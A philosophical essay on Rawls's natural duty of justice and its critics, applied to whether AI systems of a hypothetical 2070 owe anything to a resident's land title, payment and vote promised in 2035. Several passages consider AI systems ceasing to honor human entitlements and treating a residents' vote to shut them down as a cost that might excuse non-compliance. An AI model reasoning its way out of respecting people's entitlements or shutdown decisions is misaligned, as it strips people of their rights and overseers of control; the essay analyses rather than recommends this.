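# Natural duties of justice as a ground for honoring human entitlements

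## The problem of inherited promises and the idea of a natural duty

A natural duty is a moral requirement that binds people even if they have made no promise or agreement and accepted no benefit. The duty not to injure a stranger is a clear example. Philosophers have used the idea mostly to explain why people who never agreed to join a state should still support its laws and courts. Immanuel Kant defended a version of it in the eighteenth century, and the best-known modern version is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999). Critics such as A. John Simmons doubt that such general duties can bind anyone to one particular state.

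The idea also bears on artificial intelligence. Governments and companies may promise that people will keep certain entitlements, which are things they have a recognized right to, such as a land title or a vote. Decades later, AI systems that took no part in the promise may decide whether to honor it. If those systems have a duty to respect what people hold, it may have to be a natural duty.

Suppose that in 2035 a legislature and the firms that run its AI systems reach a settlement under which every resident keeps their land title, a fixed yearly payment, and a vote. By 2070 new AI systems run the land registry, the payment fund, and the courts. Engineers built these systems after 2035, perhaps with help from the earlier ones, and nobody asked the new systems to agree to the settlement. A resident named Ana now claims all three entitlements. The systems can read the settlement, but it is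 unclear why it should give them a reason to honor her claims.

### Why a promise stops with its maker

Ana's obvious answer is that the settlement was a promise, and that people ought to keep promises. But hers is an inherited promise, one that a later party, who did not make it, is supposed to keep. A short argument stands in her way:

1. A promise binds a party only through that party's own act of promising.
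2. The AI systems of 2070 performed no such act in 2035, because they did not exist.
3. So the promise of 2035 does not bind the AI systems of 2070.

The first premise has a long history. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke held that a man's promises bind him, but that he "cannot, by any compact whatsoever, bind his children or posterity", because a grown son is as free as his father was. H. L. A. Hart gave a modern version in 1955, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes. He held that when a right arises from a special transaction between people, only the parties to that transaction have the right and the matching obligation.

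Locke does allow a father to attach conditions to his land, so that a son who wants the estate has to join the commonwealth that governs it. Someone might similarly argue that if the systems of 2070 take over the registry, they take it with Ana's title attached. But in Locke's example, the son is bound by his own decision to take the land, not by his father's promise.

Ana could still have a claim against the later systems in three ways. They might ratify the promise themselves, her long reliance on it might give her a claim even against parties who never made it, or they might count as successors who take over the original party's obligations.

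The argument removes only one reason for the systems to honor Ana's claim to her land. Every other reason still applies, so the argument does not permit them to do as they like with it. The people who made the promise also remain bound by it. A legislator who was forty in 2035 would still be bound at seventy-five in 2070, despite no longer having any control over the registry.

The argument also does not depend on the later party being an AI, since a voter born in 2040 made no promise in 2035 either. Axel Gosseries, in *Should They Honor the Promises of Their Parents' Leaders?* (2007), raised the question about sovereign debt, where a government borrows and citizens who had no part in the loan may have to repay it. He looked for the answer in theories of fair distribution. His analysis starts from generations that do not overlap, and he held that its conclusions also apply to the usual case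 of generations that do.

Engineers would find it hard to avoid this problem by building AI systems to honor the settlement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on guarantees that the United States might give about the conduct of its AI systems, explains that a guarantee built into one system may not carry over to the next system it helps to build. One possible fix is for each system to refuse to help create a successor that lacks the guarantee. But steering behavior reliably across many generations is presumably harder than steering it once, and the method would probably mean suppressing developers' ability to change a system's goals, which many researchers think is needed to prevent accidents. The same technology could also lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

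Even if the chain held, it would explain why the systems of 2070 do honor Ana's title, but not why they should. That gap matters because, as Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue, the dead subject later generations to their will when later officials treat the inherited norms as giving them reasons and have the power to enforce them. In Ana's case, AI systems have the officials' role. If they don't treat the settlement as giving them reasons, it stops working, whatever the text of the law.

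### Hume on fathers, children and keeping one's word

Philosophers discussed this problem long ago in terms of subjects and kings. One British party traced the duty to obey a government to an original contract, in which the people promised obedience in return for justice and protection. In *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume made two objections to this theory that also apply to Ana's case.

Hume's first argument concerns whether consent can be inherited. He grants that people may once have agreed to live under a common power, but he says the agreement is so ancient, and so many changes of government have wiped it out, that it can have no authority now. To support a present government, the theory must also suppose that the consent of the fathers binds the children "even to the most remote generations". Hume replies briefly that republican writers will never allow this, so the theory's own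 supporters reject a premise it needs. Locke, its best-known defender, had explicitly rejected that premise.

Locke tried to solve this by finding a new promise in each generation. He argued that anyone who holds land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly consents to its laws. Hume replied that if a man is carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by leaping into the sea, his staying does not show that he accepts the captain's rule. Hume thought tacit consent requires a person to believe the matter depends on his choice. An AI system that its operators install in the land registry seems much like the sleeping man, so the fact that it runs the registry is poor evidence that it has promised Ana anything.

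Hume observes that if one generation left all at once and another took its place, "as is the case with silk-worms and butterflies", the newcomers could set up whatever government they liked without regard to their ancestors' laws. But because people die and are born every hour, stability requires new arrivals to keep roughly to the path they find. AI systems can arrive all at once, since an operator could replace every model in the registry overnight. The residents still come and go one at a time, and they plan their lives around the rules they grew up with. Hume's case for continuity therefore holds for residents like Ana. Whether it gives the systems a reason to maintain that continuity depends on whether they owe the residents any concern in the first place.

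The second, deeper objection starts from Hume's question of why anyone is bound to keep a promise at all. He answers that people could have no security in their dealings with one another if they did not keep their promises. But people also could not live in civilized society without laws and magistrates, and that is already a sufficient reason to obey them. Fidelity to promises and allegiance to government both rest on the general interests of society, so "we gain nothing by resolving the one into the other".

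Hume's argument also applies to the 2070 case. If Ana's lawyer found proof that the registry system had promised, on the day it was installed, to respect every title, the system could still ask why it should keep its promise. The lawyer might answer that a society falls apart if promises count for nothing, but the lawyer could have said the same about land titles without any promise. On Hume's view, the missing promise therefore matters much less to Ana's case than it seemed to.

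One serious reply, from Hart and later writers such as Joseph Raz and David Owens, is that a promise gives the promisee a limited authority over the promisor, which no appeal to the general interest can do. If the fund had promised Ana her payment, she could demand it or waive it, and a failure to pay would wrong her in particular, even if it did society no harm. Hume's argument succeeds only if promises get all their force from their social usefulness, which these writers deny. So a promise may well have given Ana something extra, and any substitute has to be judged partly by whether it gives her that too.

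Hume's own substitute has trouble on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) states the standard worry about grounding obligations in usefulness: if I can do more good by giving my money to charity than by paying my debts, I should choose charity. Likewise, a well-run fund in 2070 might find many better uses for Ana's payment. Defenders reply that we should judge general rules by their usefulness and then follow them without recalculating each time, though philosophers still dispute this reply. Hume offers a version of it when he says that authority soon falls into contempt without exact obedience. But he assumes that society could not survive without such obedience. That was plausible about magistrates in the eighteenth century, but it is much less obvious that a society whose courts, farms and power stations run on AI would collapse if the fund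 quietly stopped paying Ana.

### Acquired obligations and natural duties

This leaves room for a ground other than a promise or a calculation of the general interest. Rawls distinguishes it by dividing the moral requirements on individuals into two classes.

He calls the first class obligations, though "acquired obligations" makes the contrast clearer. They arise from something the agent voluntarily did, such as promising, marrying, taking public office or joining a game. An institution or practice determines what the agent has to do, as the rules of an office determine its holder's tasks. The agent normally owes the obligation to the particular people who cooperate in the arrangement.

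Accepting benefits can also create an acquired obligation, though merely receiving them may not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* illustrates the difference with two neighborhoods. In the first, an example from Robert Nozick, residents set up a loudspeaker system and assign each neighbor a day to provide entertainment. Someone who has heard 138 days of it through an open window seems free to decline when his turn comes. In the second, residents dig a well because their tap water is dangerous, and a man who refused to help owes a share once he begins drawing water from it. It is hard to say which case the systems of 2070 resemble, because they run on hardware and power that human society supplies, but nobody offered them the choice of doing without.

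Natural duties bind people without a promise or other voluntary act. Rawls's examples include duties not to injure other people or make them suffer needlessly, and a duty to help someone in danger or need if the risk and cost to the helper are not excessive. A bystander who watches a child drown in a shallow pond cannot excuse himself by saying he never promised to rescue anybody. Rawls calls a promise not to kill normally "ludicrously redundant" because the requirement already exists. People owe natural duties to persons generally, whatever their institutional ties.

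The vocabulary can mislead, partly because many writers use "duty" and "obligation" interchangeably. Hume also divides moral duties by motive. Some spring from instinct, like love of children or pity, and others from reflection on what society needs. He puts respect for property in the second group, but it could still be a natural duty in Rawls's sense, which requires only that the duty not depend on a prior voluntary act.

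An agent can owe a duty to everyone without having to do the same thing for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the case of a drinker at a bar who knows that someone has poisoned his neighbor's glass. He has to warn only her, but he owes her the warning because she is a person. Sitting next to her and knowing about the poison only put him in a position to act, and anyone else in that position would have the same duty. By contrast, if a man has promised a friend to remind her, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent, the promise is part of the explanation for his obligation, and a stranger on the next stool has no such obligation.

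The registry system resembles the man who knows about the poison. Only it can alter Ana's title, and that position could make a duty it owes to everyone apply to her in particular. The encyclopedia entry concedes that the line is not always clear, since someone has to explain why sitting on the stool is a mere position while being a friend is a special status. Running a land registry could be either.

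All of this assumes that a duty can bind an AI system. *Artificial Persons* (2026) examines part of that assumption by asking whether a non-sentient AI could have what Rawls calls a sense of justice, the capacity to understand principles of justice, apply them and act from them. The paper finds no obstacle to understanding and applying them, since Rawls makes only modest cognitive demands of ordinary citizens. Acting from them requires commitment as well as predictable conformity, and the paper takes commitment to depend on how reliable the underlying disposition is, not on what the agent feels. Someone who rejects this can still ask whether a natural duty binds the people who operate the systems in 2070, many of whom also promised nothing in 2035.

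Unlike the promise, natural duties would bind an agent built in 2069 as surely as one that took part in the 2035 negotiations. The difficulty lies in what they require. The duty to help people in peril would stop the fund from letting Ana starve, but it does not determine how much the fund must pay her. If the fund cut her payment by a tenth while she lived in comfort, she would not be in peril. She could call the cut a harm, but only by assuming that she already had a right to the full amount, which is the point in dispute. The same problem arises for a boundary line in the registry and for a vote, which exist because institutions define and record them. A natural duty can protect them only if it somehow works through those institutions, as Rawls thought his duty to support just institutions did.

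## Rawls's duty to support just institutions

Rawls's natural duty of justice makes that connection. It has two parts, which we can call the duty to comply and the duty to build. Where just institutions "exist and apply to us", each of us has to comply with them and do our share in them. Where they do not exist, each of us has to help establish them, at least if we can do so with little sacrifice.

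The law of the settlement fixes where Ana's boundary runs and how much the fund pays her, and the duty to comply gives an agent a moral reason to follow that law. A fund that cut her payment by a tenth would breach this duty even if she lived in comfort, a case that the duty to help people in peril would not cover. Rawls holds that people have a natural duty to comply with the constitution and with the basic laws regulating property, provided those laws are just.

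Public office is different because it brings an acquired obligation. The registry system does the work of an office it never sought, so it probably doesn't have this obligation. A company that bid for the contract to run the registry in 2070 may well have it. Rawls thinks that one person can have both a natural duty and an acquired obligation to support the same institution, and that the better-off, who gain most from offices and opportunities, are the most likely to have both.

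All of this holds only for just institutions, which for Rawls are those that satisfy two principles. Everyone must have the same full set of basic liberties. Social and economic inequalities must attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He says much less about what makes an institution "apply to" someone, and critics have challenged him on this.

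### The choice in the original position

Rawls derives the duty from the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose the basic terms of their society without knowing their own place in it. They want to advance their own interests, but since none knows whether she will be rich or poor, each has to choose terms she could accept either way. They choose the two principles for institutions first, then ask what individuals must do.

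That order narrows the options, because the rules for individuals have to fit the rules for institutions. Suppose the parties told individuals always to produce the greatest balance of satisfaction. A legislator would then have to back the statute that best meets the principles for institutions and also the statute that produces the greatest balance of satisfaction. When those are different statutes, he can't do both. The simplest fix is to define the individual's duty as a duty to support arrangements that satisfy the principles already chosen for institutions.

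The parties could still make the duty to support just institutions conditional on people having promised support or voluntarily accepted benefits. Rawls concedes that this looks closer to the spirit of a contract theory, which values free consent. But he thinks the parties would gain nothing by it, because the condition is meant to protect liberty and the first principle already guarantees equal liberties in any institution the duty covers.

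The condition would also put the parties at a disadvantage. Rawls distinguishes two reasons why people stop contributing to a scheme that benefits them all. The first is temptation, since a taxpayer enjoys a public good whether or not he pays, and only a tiny fraction of his own tax comes back to him. The second is suspicion, since even a fair-minded taxpayer may hold back if he thinks others aren't paying. Rawls gives the example of disarmament agreements, where mutual fear can keep even just people in permanent hostility because it is dangerous to follow the rules while others break them.

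Rawls also discusses the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each get one year if neither confesses and five years if both do, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years. Rawls remarks that the problem would disappear if the prisoners shared the knowledge that both accepted the principles of justice. It would not be enough for both to accept the principles privately, because each also has to be sure that the other does.

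If duties depended on voluntary acts, citizens would find it hard to get that assurance. They would have to know which of their neighbors had accepted benefits in a way that binds them. Rawls, following Hume, doubts that anyone can plausibly explain what such acceptance would be in a political system people are born into. Citizens would trust one another less, and the state might have to rely more on force. So the parties choose a simple requirement that holds regardless of anyone's voluntary acts.

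The same reasoning carries over to 2070, at least in part. Suppose the court system has to decide whether to uphold Ana's title against a neighbor. Its ruling will accomplish little if the registry then records the land in the neighbor's name. If duties depended on acceptance, the court would have to find out what every system installed since 2035 had accepted. If the duty is natural, the court can skip that inquiry, but it still needs to know whether the registry will do its duty, and no moral principle can settle that. Rawls doesn't claim that one can. He relies on public knowledge that citizens have an effective sense of justice, and he keeps fines and penalties. His argument also assumes that people need one another's cooperation, and systems far stronger than the residents may not need theirs.

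Rawls uses the imagined agreement in the original position to find out which principles are right, not as a promise that binds people. Once we have the principles, he says, we can forget about the original position and apply them like any others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", which would be a decisive objection if the agreement were supposed to bind the systems of 2070 as a real promise would. Someone who rejects Rawls's method can still accept the duty. George Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, notes that Simmons does roughly this. Simmons accepts a duty to support just governments when the burden isn't great, without deriving it from any hypothetical choice, and denies only that it ties people to their own government in particular.

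### Why Rawls gave up fair play as the general ground

In an earlier essay, "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play" (1964), Rawls had instead based the duty to obey the law on fairness. He considered just schemes whose advantages depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. Cooperating requires each person to give something up, and any one person could enjoy the advantages without doing her part. Rawls argued that someone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme owes her share in return.

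Readers disagree about what Rawls meant by "accepted." According to the reference entry *Natural duty of justice* (2015), merely receiving benefits is enough on the early view. But the passage Klosko quotes from the essay concerns a person who has accepted them, and *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, a reply to Rawls, also took him to mean a voluntary act.

By the time of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls thought the view failed on this point. The main benefits of a state are public goods such as national defense, which reach everyone in the territory whether they want them or not. If the obligation depends on a voluntary act, a defender of the view must identify the act and the citizens who have performed it, and Rawls found no clear way to do so. He concluded that citizens generally have no political obligation, strictly speaking, and relied on the natural duty instead. He kept a smaller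 role for fairness, as a ground of obligation for people who take office or use the system to advance their own aims.

Rawls himself points out another gap in the essay. Fair play and the duty of justice both presuppose just institutions, so neither alone explains why anyone should comply with an unjust law.

### How just the institutions have to be

Ana needs that gap filled, because no real settlement will be perfectly just. The 2035 settlement may have paid everyone the same regardless of need, or confirmed some titles that earlier owners had acquired unfairly. Rawls's duty covers such cases if a society's main institutions are just or "as just as it is reasonable to expect" given its situation.

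His reason is that even a just constitution is an imperfect procedure. Legislatures have to work by some form of majority vote, and majorities make mistakes out of ignorance or self-interest. People who support the constitution have to accept that it will sometimes produce bad laws. In a nearly just society, then, we normally have to comply with unjust laws as well as just ones.

This has limits. Over the long run, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups, and it should not be too heavy in any particular case. The duty becomes doubtful for minorities who have suffered injustice for many years, and nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties. But Rawls adds a duty of civility, which is a duty not to treat the faults of institutions as too ready an excuse for non-compliance. The fund would be making that kind of excuse if it stopped paying Ana because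 the formula was slightly too generous to landowners.

Rawls says little about where the limits lie. Kevin Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, considers this a more pressing problem for Rawls than the better-known question of why the duty should tie people to their own state. Walton looks for a standard in Rawls's later work, such as the idea that power is legitimate when all citizens could reasonably endorse the essentials of the constitution behind it. He finds no explanation there of why institutions must meet that standard rather than a higher or lower one.

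Walton himself proposes that institutions are just enough if, in the circumstances, keeping them is more likely to promote justice than replacing them with others or with none. This comparison covers everything that affects the outcome, including the losses a change would bring and the reactions of people who disagree about what justice is. Walton likens it to Hume's weighing of the consequences of keeping or overthrowing a government, but he counts consequences for justice and does not share Hume's confidence that upheaval is nearly always worse.

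One worry is that a wicked regime could pass this test if it crushed opposition so thoroughly that nobody could realistically replace it. Walton replies that keeping a regime cannot be the likelier way to promote justice if keeping it is not likely to promote justice at all. This reply deals with the worst regimes but is less helpful about a bad regime that does a little good and that nobody can dislodge. Kent Greenawalt had already concluded in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law* (1985) that a natural duty to obey exists but does not cover every application of even just laws, and he found no sharp line for unjust laws and regimes.

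Walton applies his test to institutions rather than to individual laws because he thinks that obeying a law means following it because it is the law. Someone who returns a dropped wallet because she thinks keeping it would be unjust does what the law requires, but she isn't obeying it. Philosophers call a reason to act content-independent when it comes from the fact that the law requires the act, whatever the act's merits. Ana needs the systems to have this kind of reason. If the registry kept the title in her name only because it judged her the best farmer for the land, it would have a reason to transfer the title as soon as it found a better farmer.

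Both standards carry a risk for Ana, though. What it is reasonable to expect of institutions depends partly on who is available to improve them, and AI systems in 2070 could perhaps design a fairer payment scheme than any legislature managed in 2035. On Walton's test, if replacing the fund would do more for justice than keeping it, the duty to comply no longer covers the fund, and the duty to build requires the systems to help replace it. Walton also allows that some institutions may pass while others fail, so the fund might fail even if the registry passes. Ana's best answer is that the test also counts the harm done by change. Residents have planned around the payments for thirty-five years, and many would regard replacing the fund without consulting them as an injustice in itself.

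### Klosko's dilemma

Klosko thinks Rawls's account fails on the question of how much a duty can require of people. He calls a duty weak if there is a limit to the burden it can impose and strong if there isn't. Most natural duties are weak. Klosko's later paper, *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (2020), illustrates this with two examples. If April lets Bob drown in a swimming pool because she is worried about her shoes, she deserves severe condemnation. If Dan doesn't enter a burning building to save Carol because it might collapse at any minute, few people would say he had failed in a duty.

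If the duty to comply is weak, it no longer binds people when complying becomes a considerable burden. But states require their citizens to pay heavy taxes, obey inconvenient laws, and sometimes fight in wars that may kill them. A weak duty can't support such demands, so it can't serve the purpose for which Rawls introduced it.

If the duty is instead strong, the parties in the original position need a reason to adopt it. Rawls does not make them benevolent, so they will accept a requirement only if they expect it to benefit them more than it burdens them, and an open-ended sacrifice for just institutions in general does not meet that condition. Klosko argues that they would accept a strong duty only toward institutions that supply them with essential goods, such as public order and defense. But then only the people who receive these goods owe the duty, and they owe it to the fellow citizens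 who provide them, whereas natural duties are supposed to hold between persons generally. Klosko concludes that no natural duty is strong enough to ground political obligations.

Rawls does not make clear which kind he had in mind. Both times he states the duty, he applies the cost limit to the duty to build but not to the duty to comply. Elsewhere, though, he writes as if all natural duties had exemptions for considerable cost.

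Klosko's replacement is a principle of fair play that does not require people to have accepted the benefits. In the 2020 version, people owe a share to a cooperative scheme if its benefits are worth the effort of providing them, nobody could have a satisfactory life without them, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. He argues that the parties in the original position would see no point in asking who had accepted national defense, since everyone receives it and needs it. Letting one person off would be unfair to those who contribute. If a scheme does not need everyone to contribute, a fair procedure such as a draft lottery should decide who is exempt.

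On this account, the duty to contribute depends on what the contributor receives. Klosko imagines Anne, who benefits from a community's defenses, and Ben, who lives outside the area they protect. If neither contributes, the community has a much stronger complaint against Anne. From Ana's point of view, fair play is therefore a poor substitute for the natural duty, which does not end when the benefits stop. The systems of 2070 may at first receive a good deal from human society, such as electricity and repairs. If they later supply all of it for themselves, they will be in Ben's position, and fairness will give them little reason to keep paying her.

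Klosko draws conclusions about whom people owe a duty to from the parties' reasons for adopting it, and a defender of Rawls can challenge that inference. On Rawls's account, the parties accept the duty of mutual aid partly because any of them may someday need help. It doesn't follow that April may ignore Bob if he will never be able to help her. The parties choose the principle for self-interested reasons, but it covers everyone. Similarly, they might adopt a strong duty to comply because each of them needs public order, and that duty would still bind anyone to whom a just institution applies, however little she benefits. Klosko could answer that mutual aid is a light burden, and that sensible parties would be more careful about the scope of a heavy one. That is fair, but people also most need assurance that others will do their part when their own share is burdensome.

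In a note to the 2020 paper, Klosko concedes that there is another way to avoid the problem. On a Kantian account, he writes, the duty is to avoid committing injustice, not to confer benefits, and such a duty is probably less easily overridden by costs. We don't normally think that someone may injure a stranger to save money. Rawls also finds it plausible that duties not to harm have more weight than duties to help. Striking Ana's name from the registry looks more like an injury than a failure to help, though only if the land is already hers.

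### What Ana's claims cost

Even if the duty to comply has a cost limit, it would excuse very little in Ana's case. Suppose the fund pays her $20,000 a year and the AI systems behind it control resources worth $10 trillion a year. (Both figures are invented.) Her payment takes two billionths of what they control. Someone living on $50,000 a year who gave up the same share would lose a hundredth of a cent.

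Counting everyone's payment is more realistic, since the systems can hardly honor Ana's and refuse her neighbors'. If ten million residents receive the same amount, the total is $200 billion, or 2 percent. For the person on $50,000, that would be $1,000 a year. April's shoes probably cost less, but this is still a modest tax and a much smaller burden than the risk Dan faced. The burden also shrinks over time. If the systems' resources grow by 5 percent a year and the payments stay fixed, a share of 2 percent in 2070 would have been about 11 percent in 2035 and will fall to 1 percent by about 2084.

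Even these numbers probably overstate the cost. Rawls's limit concerns the cost to the agent acting, and a fund that pays out the residents' money isn't spending its own. A bank clerk who hands a depositor her savings loses nothing by it. The fund also can't object that the money could do more good elsewhere, because that loss would fall on whoever might have received it, not on the fund.

Land is scarcer than money, so Ana's title might be more of an obstacle. Suppose the systems want to run a power line through her plot and a detour would cost $5 million. That is half a millionth of one year's resources. For the person on $50,000, the same share is two and a half cents.

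Counting Ana's vote takes the systems almost no effort, but residents could vote to cut the systems' share of electricity or to shut some of them down. Whether a shutdown is a cost to a system in Rawls's sense depends on whether the system has interests of its own. If it does, a cost limit on the duty to comply could excuse the systems from respecting the vote long before it excused them from respecting the payment. Ana therefore has good reason to hope that Rawls left the limit off the duty to comply on purpose.

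The limit does apply to the duty to build. Suppose the fund has collapsed by 2070 and someone has to set up a new one. If this took 2 percent of the systems' resources, the burden would hardly excuse them. Laura Valentini raises a different obstacle in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*. She argues that people share the work of building and reforming institutions, and that justice permits someone to do nothing if she can foresee that her fair share will achieve nothing because others won't do theirs. So the more injustice noncompliance causes, the less the duty requires of each person.

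Valentini thinks that most of what individuals owe one another then falls under the duty of beneficence. That would leave Ana worse off. Beneficence would require someone to feed her if she went hungry, but on Valentini's account she would have no standing to demand even that, let alone the rest of her payment. However, the argument depends on single individuals being unable to determine how everyone else will act, so it would not apply to a system with enough resources to rebuild the fund alone.

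## Waldron on how an institution comes to apply to someone

Rawls's duty to comply covers only institutions that "exist and apply to us". If the settlement of 2035 does not apply to the AI systems of 2070, the duty gives them no reason to comply with it, however just the settlement is. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes the best-known attempt to explain that phrase in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993). He leaves unjust states for later work, because critics had denied that a natural duty could bind people even to perfectly just ones.

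### Two objections to the natural duty

Ronald Dworkin objected that a natural duty to support just institutions does not explain why Britons owe anything special to Britain. Waldron calls this the special-allegiance objection and restates it with New Zealand and France. If both countries have just legal systems, the duty gives someone in Lyon the same reason to support New Zealand's courts as someone in Auckland has, but most people think the Aucklander owes those courts more.

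Acquired obligations explain the difference easily. If New Zealanders have promised one another to keep their laws, or have benefited from one another's law-abiding conduct, they owe something to New Zealand that the French do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin instead held that people have obligations simply because they occupy a role in a relationship, such as friend or sibling, and that a political community is such a relationship. Critics reply that citizens of a modern state are mostly strangers. Dworkin's explanation would also be hard to extend to the registry system in 2070 unless the system already counted as a fellow member of Ana's community.

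The other objection, which Waldron calls the application objection, comes from Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Simmons holds that a theory of political obligation has to explain what ties a person to one particular state, which he calls the particularity requirement. He imagines that a group in Montana sets up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs and pays special unemployment benefits. It distributes these justly and funds them from members' dues. The Institute then expands eastward and bills Simmons, who never joined. It applies to him in a weak sense, because it is for philosophers and he is one, but he thinks he has no duty to pay.

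Simmons then makes the Institute more like a state. Social pressure forces all philosophers onto a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the Institute enforces its dues and also forbids plagiarism, modal fallacies and discussion of Merleau-Ponty. The residents gradually accept its right to do this, and a child born there counts as a philosopher until she leaves. Simmons thinks that being born where the Institute enforces its rules still doesn't bind her to them, since being born isn't something she did. If she later consents to the rules, takes office or willingly accepts substantial benefits, she owes the Institute something because of those acts.

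Simmons concludes that if an institution applies to everyone who grows up in its territory, Rawls's duty covers all of them, but nothing explains why it binds them. If the institution applies only to people who have joined in some way, he argues, the duty binds them only because of obligations they had already acquired. The registry system is in much the same position as the child in Gary, because its engineers installed it in a place where the rules were already in force.

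Simmons also questions Rawls's reasons for leaving consent out. A requirement of consent protects people from unjust governments and also from just ones they don't want. And leaving it out won't make people trust one another more if they aren't sure that an institution binds someone merely by applying to him.

The limited duty Simmons accepts covers all just institutions, wherever they are. He treats nearness as a practical matter, much as a person in need is easier to help when nearby. On this view, the systems of 2070 would have some reason to support Ana's land registry. But they would have as much reason to support an equally just registry on another continent, and could shift their help there if it did more good.

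### The Rainbow Warrior

Waldron starts his reply with people who owe something to institutions that aren't theirs. A New Zealander visiting France should drive on the right and pay the hotel tax. The example doesn't favor either side, since he chose to enter France and enjoys its benefits. So Waldron looks for a case in which the person has neither consented nor benefited.

In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbor, killing one activist. The environmental group Greenpeace had used the ship to harass French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had no legal system, so Waldron concentrates on what followed. By his account, French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believed that they urged their agents to lie in court. After the agents pleaded guilty to manslaughter, France persuaded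 other governments to put economic pressure on New Zealand to release them.

Waldron thinks the officials were wrong to obstruct a fair criminal justice system, even though they had never promised to respect New Zealand's courts and had probably received no benefits from them. The only principle that seems to him to explain the wrong is that everyone everywhere has a duty not to undermine just institutions. He admits in a note that New Zealand's police would normally have helped the French police with such inquiries, so the French might also have failed to return a favor. His second example, which avoids this complication, is a rich playboy who bribes judges in a foreign country to return false verdicts, purely for the fun of exposing its legal system as rotten.

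Tunick (1998), in *The Scope of Our Natural Duties*, is less sure about both examples. The French officials believed that France had a right to test its weapons and that their agents had been defending it, so they could have denied that they were obstructing justice. The playboy clearly acts wrongly, but Tunick thinks there are simpler explanations of why. If a bribed judge frees a drug dealer who then has the informers killed, the playboy is partly responsible for their deaths, and a principle against causing avoidable harm is enough to condemn him.

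That explanation works well for a death but less well for a loss of property. Suppose the playboy bribes a judge to award a disputed house to a woman's brother. She is harmed only if the house was rightfully hers, and a court may be the only body that could settle that. The same goes for a cut in Ana's payment. Where institutions define an entitlement, Waldron's duty not to undermine them therefore adds something to a general principle against harm.

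### Principles with a limited range

The Rainbow Warrior example shows at most that outsiders owe something to New Zealand's institutions. Waldron still has to explain why New Zealanders owe them more. He begins with a father, Hobbes, who has five children and one cake and decides that each child should get an equal amount. Calvin, a neighbor's child watching over the fence, points out that this principle entitles him to a slice. Hobbes replies that he meant each of his own children. This limit might not be arbitrary, even if Calvin complains that it is. Calvin's own parents may already have served him cake, or the neighborhood may have a rule that parents feed their own children.

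Waldron calls such a principle range-limited, because it settles claims only among a certain set of people. Rawls used such principles when he imagined each society as a closed system. Waldron thinks that assumption needs a defense, since the poorest New Zealander is much better off than most people in Bangladesh, and anyone arguing for dividing New Zealand's wealth among New Zealanders can't ignore Bangladeshis.

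Waldron takes his defense of the limit from Kant, who held that people who cannot avoid living side by side have to enter a common legal order. People come into conflict most often, and most dangerously, with their neighbors, so they have to start with a just settlement among themselves rather than wait until everyone in the world is ready to settle every conflict at once. Waldron treats the limit as provisional, since people have to extend their legal order, and perhaps rethink it, as their dealings spread.

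### Three demands on insiders and outsiders

Suppose that an institution, L, administers a principle of justice, P1, under which two people, A and B, must share a fund equally. Waldron argues that L can do this only if people accept three requirements:

- P1, the principle itself: A and B must each take no more than an equal share.
- P2: A and B must accept L's supervision in carrying out P1.
- P3: nobody may undermine L's work, whether or not they have a claim on the fund.

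P2 matters when A and B disagree about what counts as an equal share. They can tell a passer-by who offers an opinion that it's none of her business, but they have to treat the decision of an official of L, acting in that role, as settling the matter. Ana needs this kind of deference from a neighbor who disputes her boundary. Even if he is a better surveyor than anyone at the registry, her title gives her little security if he can redraw the line whenever he thinks the registry has made a mistake.

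P1 and P2 bind only insiders. Someone is an insider if part of the institution's purpose is to do justice to some claim of hers, along with the other claims it deals with. New Zealand's tax and welfare offices exist partly to work out what each resident should pay and receive, so residents are insiders. People in France are usually outsiders, but a French company whose dispute properly comes before a New Zealand court has to accept a just ruling as a New Zealander would.

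P3 binds everyone, and Waldron justifies it by the bad consequences of interference. If a mischievous third person upsets the division of the fund, A may end up with more than he is entitled to as against B. Even people with no stake in the fund can see that this is bad. Waldron compares this to contract law, where a contract gives A and B rights only against each other, but an outsider who persuades A to break it can still wrong B.

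Waldron's distinction between insiders and outsiders is his answer to Dworkin. Dworkin considered the reply that Britons simply have more opportunities to help British institutions, and he thought it missed the special character of their bond with those institutions. Waldron agrees, but his distinction doesn't depend on opportunity. A skilled hacker in Lyon might be able to affect New Zealand's tax system more than anyone in Auckland, but she would still be an outsider because the system doesn't exist to settle her claims. Waldron concedes that he hasn't explained patriotism. After years in the United States he still felt a fierce loyalty to New Zealand, including its sports teams, and he thought this had nothing to do with principles of justice.

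### Just, effective and legitimate

Waldron has so far assumed that some organization is entitled to be L. But an insurgent movement can also appoint officials and pass laws for a whole population, and its laws might be just. Waldron therefore requires an organization to pass three tests before it can claim anyone's compliance.

For Waldron, the organization must be just, both in its own workings and in the principles it applies. It must also be effective, that is, able to do justice in the territory it claims. Nobody has a natural duty to support a lost cause such as a hopeless insurgency. The effectiveness condition may look circular, since an organization is effective only if people comply with it. Waldron replies that each person needs assurance only about the others. Most people find that those around them already support an organization, so the condition is usually met by the time they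 think about it.

Finally, the institution must be legitimate, by which Waldron means that there is a good reason to recognize it rather than a rival. He mentions Northern Ireland, where in some Catholic enclaves the Irish Republican Army punished muggers, collected funds and distributed welfare alongside the British state. Even if, for the sake of argument, both organizations were just, they could make incompatible demands, and each would want money.

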